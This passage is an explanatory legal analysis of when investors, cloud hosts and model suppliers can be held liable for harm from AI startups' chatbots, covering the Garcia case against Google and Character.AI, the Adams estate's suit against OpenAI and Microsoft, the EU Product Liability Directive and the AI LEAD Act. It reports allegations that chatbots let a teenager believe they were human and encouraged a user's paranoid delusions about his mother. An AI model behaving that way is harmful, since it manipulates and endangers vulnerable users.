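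Under these rules, a family may not be able to collect the full award from the richest defendant. In Florida, Garcia could have won everything she asked for from a jury and still been unable to make Google pay for Character.AI's share of the fault. A defendant in Florida or Texas can also ask the jury to assign fault to a company that is not at the trial, so Google could have blamed the bankrupt startup.

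The exceptions would have made some of the families' allegations more important. One was that Google and the founders had agreed the two men would leave and develop the chatbot outside Google's safety rules. In Colorado, where two of the families sued, proof of a common plan could have raised the amount Google owed in the example from $4 million to $20 million. But the families would have had to prove a plan to commit the wrong itself. An agreement that the founders would leave Google, or even take more risks than Google would, might not have been enough.

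New York's exception looks easier to meet because it covers people who knowingly act together and does not separately require a conspiracy. Someone who proved that Google knowingly aided Character.AI's wrongdoing could reasonably argue that the two acted in concert. Google would answer that a supplier and its customer are not acting together merely because one knows what the other is doing.

In Texas, the list of crimes includes injuring a child, but the plaintiff must also prove a specific intent to do harm. No public evidence comes close to showing that Google had such intent. Florida's exception for intentional wrongs would have helped Garcia little, because Conway had dismissed her claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, and most of her remaining claims concerned defective products and negligence.

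## What the case means for other companies that back AI startups

Most of Google's ties to Character.AI are common in the AI industry. Large companies invest in startups, rent them computers, supply them with models, license their technology, hire their founders and distribute their apps. Google's lawyers wrote that its alleged roles as investor, cloud provider and former employer were "far too tenuously connected" to the harm, as quoted by Insurance Journal. Conway let the claims go forward, but she relied on some ties much more than others, so a company with only one or two of these ties could be in a very different position.

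### Which ties create which risks

| Tie | Main legal theory | What the plaintiff must prove | Support in the Google litigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning shares | The owner's own misconduct, or piercing the corporate veil | The owner took part in the harmful decision, or abused the startup's separate legal status | Almost none. Google held a note, and Conway did not treat the startup as an extension of Google |
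| Lending | Aiding and abetting | The lender actually knew of the wrong, and its money substantially helped | Little. The note showed a financial interest, but Conway relied mainly on technology and computing |
| Standard cloud hosting | Aiding and abetting | The host actually knew of the wrong and gave more than a routine service | Little. Conway stressed that Google had catered to the startup's needs |
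| Tailored computing | Aiding and abetting | The host actually knew of the wrong, and its special help contributed to it | Some. The claim survived a motion to dismiss |
| Supplying a model | Component part manufacturer | The model was defective and caused the harm, or the supplier helped to integrate it in a way that made the app defective | The most, although nobody proved that Google had supplied one |
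| Licensing a startup's model | Unjust enrichment, or successor liability | The licensee took a benefit directly from the user, or in substance took over the startup | Little. Conway rejected the claim based on licensed models |
| Hiring a startup's founders | Successor liability, as part of a larger takeover | The new employer in substance took over the startup's business | None. No court ruled on it |
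| Distributing the app | Strict liability as a seller, or fraud over an age rating | The store counts as the seller of a defective product, or knowingly misled parents | Untested. The cases settled first |

Owning shares rarely makes an investor liable by itself, however large the stake. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company does not have to pay for pollution from its subsidiary's factory just because it owns the subsidiary, but may have to pay if it ran the factory itself. A backer can also own a large stake without much control. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no voting rights or board seat.

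An investor takes a larger risk if it also helps the company in other ways. The tobacco company Altria bought 35% of the e-cigarette maker Juul in 2018 for $12.8 billion. Plaintiffs who blamed Juul for teenage vaping also sued Altria, alleging that it had helped Juul get shelf space in shops and advertise to smokers. A federal judge let many of those claims proceed, and in 2023 Altria agreed to pay $235 million to settle. The case against Altria depended heavily on how it had helped Juul's sales, and Garcia's lawyers had no comparable evidence about Google.

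The line between standard hosting and tailored computing is harder to draw, because most large cloud customers get some tailored help. A better test would be what the host tailored. An engineer who makes a chatbot run faster has helped the business without affecting whether the chatbot claims to be human, while one who helps train it to keep teenagers talking has contributed to the alleged defect.

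The same question matters for companies that supply models. A startup may remove a general-purpose model's protections against conversations about self-harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a paper on AI accountability, argues that such a change should reduce the model maker's liability and increase the startup's. Blaming the startup would be much harder if the model maker had itself customised the model as a companion for teenagers.

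Courts have disagreed about whether an online shop is liable for defective products that other businesses sell through it, and app stores raise the same question. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another business had sold through its website. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), because Amazon had never owned the remote control that injured a toddler. Google Play similarly offers apps made by other companies, but an app store could also rely on Section 230 and argue that software is not a product. The store's own statements about an app, such as an age rating, may therefore create more legal risk than hosting it.

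### Why the direction of a licence matters

In the August 2024 deal Google took a licence from Character.AI instead of granting one, which makes a large difference to liability.

If a large company lets a startup build a companion app on its model, and the model's replies lead a teenager to believe it is a real person, the harm comes from something the large company made. If the startup instead built the model and licenses it to the large company, the startup's app contains nothing the large company made. The licence fee may keep the startup in business, but that makes the large company a source of money, like an investor.

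A company that licenses a startup's model faces a risk if it uses the model in its own products, because it is then responsible to its own users. Google said it had not used Character.AI's models in this way. Google also faces claims as the maker of its own AI, including a suit by the parents of a 13-year-old who allegedly used that AI to plan suicide. Euronews' *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide* (2026) reported the suit in November.

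OpenAI licenses its models to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power. Sayidali suggests in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that the exclusivity, revenue sharing and support in their partnership could be a basis for holding Microsoft liable as a component part manufacturer. But exclusivity and revenue sharing show only that two companies are close. A plaintiff injured by ChatGPT would still have to identify a part that Microsoft supplied and show how it contributed to the defect.

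### The Adams case against OpenAI and Microsoft

A lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Greenwich, Connecticut, tests a different way of holding a backer liable. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December. It was reported to be the first wrongful death case over a chatbot to target Microsoft (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*).

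The estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's delusions that his mother was spying on him and had tried to poison him. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing her. The claims include defective design and failure to warn, and the bank suing for the estate wants punitive damages, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). It also wants a court to order OpenAI to add safeguards.

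The allegation against Microsoft is about the decision to release OpenAI's GPT-4o model in May 2024. The estate says that OpenAI squeezed months of safety tests into a week to beat Google to market by a day. Microsoft allegedly approved the release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", as Collins and colleagues quoted the complaint. If the estate can prove this, Microsoft will have taken part in the decision to release the product, and the estate will not need to argue that Microsoft's computers or money made it responsible.

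The Texas families alleged that Google controlled Character.AI's design, but they did not identify a specific meeting or decision. The claim that Microsoft approved GPT-4o is more specific and easier to check. Microsoft has publicly described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with OpenAI, that reviewed models before release. The board's records could show whether it considered GPT-4o, what it knew about the tests and whether it could have stopped the launch.

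Even good evidence that Microsoft approved the release would leave gaps in the estate's case. Conway required actual knowledge of the wrong for aiding and abetting, and a company can know that its partner shortened safety tests without knowing that the product is defective. If Microsoft had no power to block the release, its approval may have made no difference. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT during the roughly 15 months between the launch and Adams's death. The estate would have to connect the tests that OpenAI allegedly skipped to the behaviour that harmed her.

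The estate also sued 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. One of those investors could ask to be dropped for the same reason as any shareholder, unless the estate finds that the investor took part in the decisions about GPT-4o.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI, over the objection of First County Bank (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). He paused all 12, including any challenges to the complaints, until a judge was assigned to manage them. Microsoft would need such a challenge to leave the case early, as Google had tried to do in Florida. No ruling on the claims against Microsoft was public by early December 2026.

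Soelberg's estate has a separate case against OpenAI in federal court over his suicide. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while the state case continued, according to the Daily Journal (2026), so evidence about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o could emerge first in the federal case.

The organisations that represented Garcia also filed seven of the other cases in the California group. They had sued Google along with Character.AI, but in these cases they sued OpenAI and Altman and left Microsoft out. OpenAI built its own model and has far more money than Character.AI had, so a family suing it has less need of a second defendant.

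### Later rulings on backers

No court is known to have adopted or rejected Conway's reasoning about suppliers in another AI injury case. The other families' suits against Google were the most likely to test it, but they settled in January 2026. More suits could follow. In a November 2025 filing in the Superior Court of California, Garcia's lawyers said they represented several more families who had not yet sued "the Character.AI defendants". It is not public whether the settlement covered those families.

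The closest later ruling came in a business dispute, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Musk sued OpenAI for turning a charity into a profit-making company and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the alleged breach of charitable trust. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers threw out two other claims against Microsoft but let this one go to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). The claim against Microsoft thus survived summary judgment, the stage at which Goldman thought Garcia's claim might fail.

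The jury found in May that Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), so it never decided whether Microsoft had helped. The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026).

The January ruling shows that a claim of this kind against a large AI investor can reach a jury, but it gives injured users only limited help. An investor normally studies a company's structure before putting in billions of dollars, so it may well know about a change to that structure. It is much less likely to know what a chatbot is generating for one vulnerable user.

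### How similar deals compare

Before Conway ruled, Insurance Journal suggested that companies might "think twice" about deals like Google's if Google remained a defendant. Less than two months after the May 2025 order, Google made a similar deal, paying $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made an AI tool for programmers, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's chip designs and hired its founder in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion.

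These deals do not prove that the ruling had no effect, because they carried little risk of the same kind. A programming tool can write faulty code and a chip can fail, but neither is likely to draw a teenager into a romantic attachment, as a companion chatbot can. The AI company Cognition also agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf's business within days, so anyone with an old claim against Windsurf would have had a more obvious company to pursue than Google.

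Amazon's June 2024 deal with Adept was similar in form to Google's deal with Character.AI. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and most of its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology for automating office work. But Adept's tools were for businesses and its models had not come from Amazon, so the deal had very little of what Conway relied on in the Character.AI case.

Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection is the closest match to Google's deal with Character.AI. Inflection ran Pi, a chatbot designed to be a supportive companion. Microsoft, already an investor, agreed to pay a reported $650 million, mostly for a licence, and hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff. But Inflection's leading founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had come from Google, and nobody has claimed that Pi's model was first built at Microsoft. A user harmed by Pi before the deal therefore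 could not make Garcia's most important allegation, that the chatbot's model was first built at the company backing the startup.

In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology together counted as a merger, then cleared the deal. An American court would not have to follow that decision, and British merger law concerns competition, not injured customers. Still, the decision shows that officials can judge a licence-and-hire deal by its substance rather than its legal form, as the families would have wanted a court to do with Google's.

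Disney made an arrangement with Character.AI in 2026, a year after complaining about its harmful chatbots, so it could hardly claim that it didn't know the risks. But Disney is not known to have supplied the app with a model or computing power, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that it had helped.

### The new EU rules on components

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will soon give injured people a more direct way to bring claims against some suppliers. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Conway had to decide whether an app could be a product under Florida law, but the directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, as *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes.

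The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component strictly liable if the component makes the finished product defective and the product's manufacturer agreed to include it. A company that supplies a faulty model to a companion app could therefore have to compensate an injured user even if the company was careful. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the instructions the product's manufacturer gave it.

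Under the directive, components can include digital services that a product needs in order to work. A cloud host might therefore count as a component maker, since a chatbot stops when its servers do. But the host would be liable only if its service was defective and made the app defective. Servers that work as intended while running a dangerous chatbot would probably not meet that test, so the directive is a much greater risk for model suppliers than for ordinary hosts. It does not make investors liable for owning shares.

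The directive also makes it easier to prove what happened inside other companies, which was a problem for Garcia. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The defendant can then try to disprove it. Companies liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it, so a supplier could have to pay a bankrupt startup's share.

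None of this would have changed the Garcia case, which involved an American user and earlier events. A European family with a similar case would still need some evidence that a backer had supplied part of the app.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a comparable federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would let people sue in federal court over harm from AI products. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, but according to wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*, the bill had not moved beyond the Senate Judiciary Committee by mid-2026.

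Under the bill, as PolicyRisk summarises it, claimants could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. They would still have to prove that the product caused the harm. The bill would limit a developer's strict liability if the company deploying the product had made a major change without permission, which would protect a model supplier whose customer removed its safeguards.

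The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025) has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. A company that supplied a model could plausibly count as a developer. One that only invested in a startup or rented it computers would not easily fit either category, so plaintiffs would probably still need theories such as aiding and abetting. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so many state claims could continue alongside it.

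California has already enacted a narrower rule. Since January 2026, a company sued there over harm involving an AI system it developed, modified or used cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule can apply to a model supplier as well as the company running the app. It does not create new grounds for liability, and a supplier can still argue that it did not cause the harm.

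### Would wider liability make AI safer?

Supporters of wider liability argue that it would make companies deal with safety before anyone is hurt. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represented Garcia, endorsed the AI LEAD Act, arguing that product liability encourages companies to consider safety throughout design and development. Sayidali makes a similar argument, citing improvements that followed lawsuits over cars and medicines. She suggests that a model supplier could build in safeguards, or require a startup to run safety tests and use content filters before putting the model in a consumer product.

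A backer is sometimes well placed to demand such things. Character.AI could have ignored advice from an outside critic more easily than a condition from the company that supplied its computers. Google Play reportedly got Character.AI to strengthen its filters by warning that it might remove the app. A large backer also has more to lose than a startup, which has less reason to worry about a judgment it could never pay.

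Whether liability has this effect depends on the rule. Suppose a startup's app has a 1% chance of causing an injury for which a court would award $20 million, an expected cost of $200,000. A safety review would cost the backer $50,000 and halve the risk, saving $100,000 on average, so the review is worth doing.

If the backer must pay for the injury regardless of what it knew, it will order the review, because its total expected cost falls from $200,000 to $150,000. If it must pay only when it knew of the danger, it can avoid paying for either the review or the injury by not looking. A review might even produce an email that a plaintiff later uses against it. Liability for aiding and abetting can therefore reward a backer for staying ignorant. A court can limit this by treating a deliberate effort to avoid the truth as knowledge, but that would miss most backers, who would never ask about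 the danger.

In *Kohler*, the Florida mower case, the engine maker was likewise in a better position because it had kept its distance and had not reviewed the mower for safety. Microsoft's alleged role in approving GPT-4o raises the same problem. If taking part in joint safety reviews gets large companies sued and staying out does not, they may leave the reviews to startups. Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether a backer did its review carefully, instead of treating the review itself as evidence against the backer.

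A broad rule could also discourage companies from backing useful products. In the example, a backer that earns less than $150,000 from the startup would refuse to deal with it, even after allowing for the review. That would be a good result if the app were likely to do more harm than good. But the backer receives only a small part of any benefit to users, so it may refuse even if the app is useful. Larger startups could buy insurance or offer to cover the backer's losses. A new startup might only be able to promise to cover them, and that promise may be worth little if the startup goes bankrupt, as Character.AI did.

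Goldman predicted that model makers would stop supplying outside developers and feared that this would concentrate the industry further. Small developers could turn to models that anyone can download, but the makers of those models have less control over what happens to them. Someone injured by such an app might then have no well-funded company to sue, only the app's developer.

These objections are strongest for hosts and passive investors, which usually cannot see or change what a chatbot generates. They are weaker for a company that supplies the model, since it can test the model and add protections before handing it over. A host that receives a detailed warning about a particular app falls in between. It could ask the startup to fix the problem and cut off service if it refuses, but a rule requiring this after every complaint would give hosts a strong reason to drop lawful customers.

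A rule based on control is still hard to apply when several companies have shaped the same system. One company may supply the training data and another the model, while a third adapts the model and a fourth runs the app. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, so that a court could assign liability to the company controlling the layer that failed. Such a register might have settled early in the case whether Character.AI contained any Google model. It would be less useful when a failure came from how two layers worked together.

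*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* instead discusses arrangements that do not depend on tracing every cause. Under one, modelled on American pollution law, each contributor would owe a share of the cost unless it could show that it should not. Another would resemble the insurance pool that nuclear operators pay into. The paper also cites the US vaccine injury fund, which makes roughly 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay families when a startup is bankrupt, but it would do little to improve safety unless companies with riskier products paid more into it.
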